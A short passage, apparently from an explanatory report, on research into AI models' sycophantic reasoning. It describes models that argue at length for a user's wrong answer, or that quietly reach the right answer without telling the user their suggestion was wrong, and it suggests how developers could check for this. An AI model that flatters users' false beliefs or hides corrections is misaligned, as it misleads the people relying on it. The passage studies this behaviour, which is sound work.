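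The researchers also tracked which answer three of the models favoured as they reasoned. This preference could move towards the user's answer or away from it. When it moved away, the written reasoning rarely contained an explicit correction, so the model could reach the right answer without telling the user that their suggestion was wrong.

Users may find it harder to give up a false belief when the assistant argues for it at length than when it merely accepts it. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were more likely to accept a wrong answer from an AI when it gave reasons. A developer who rewards reasoning should therefore check the steps as well as the final answer, for instance by recalculating the sums and looking up the facts the model cites. They should also check that the reply tells the user what was wrong.
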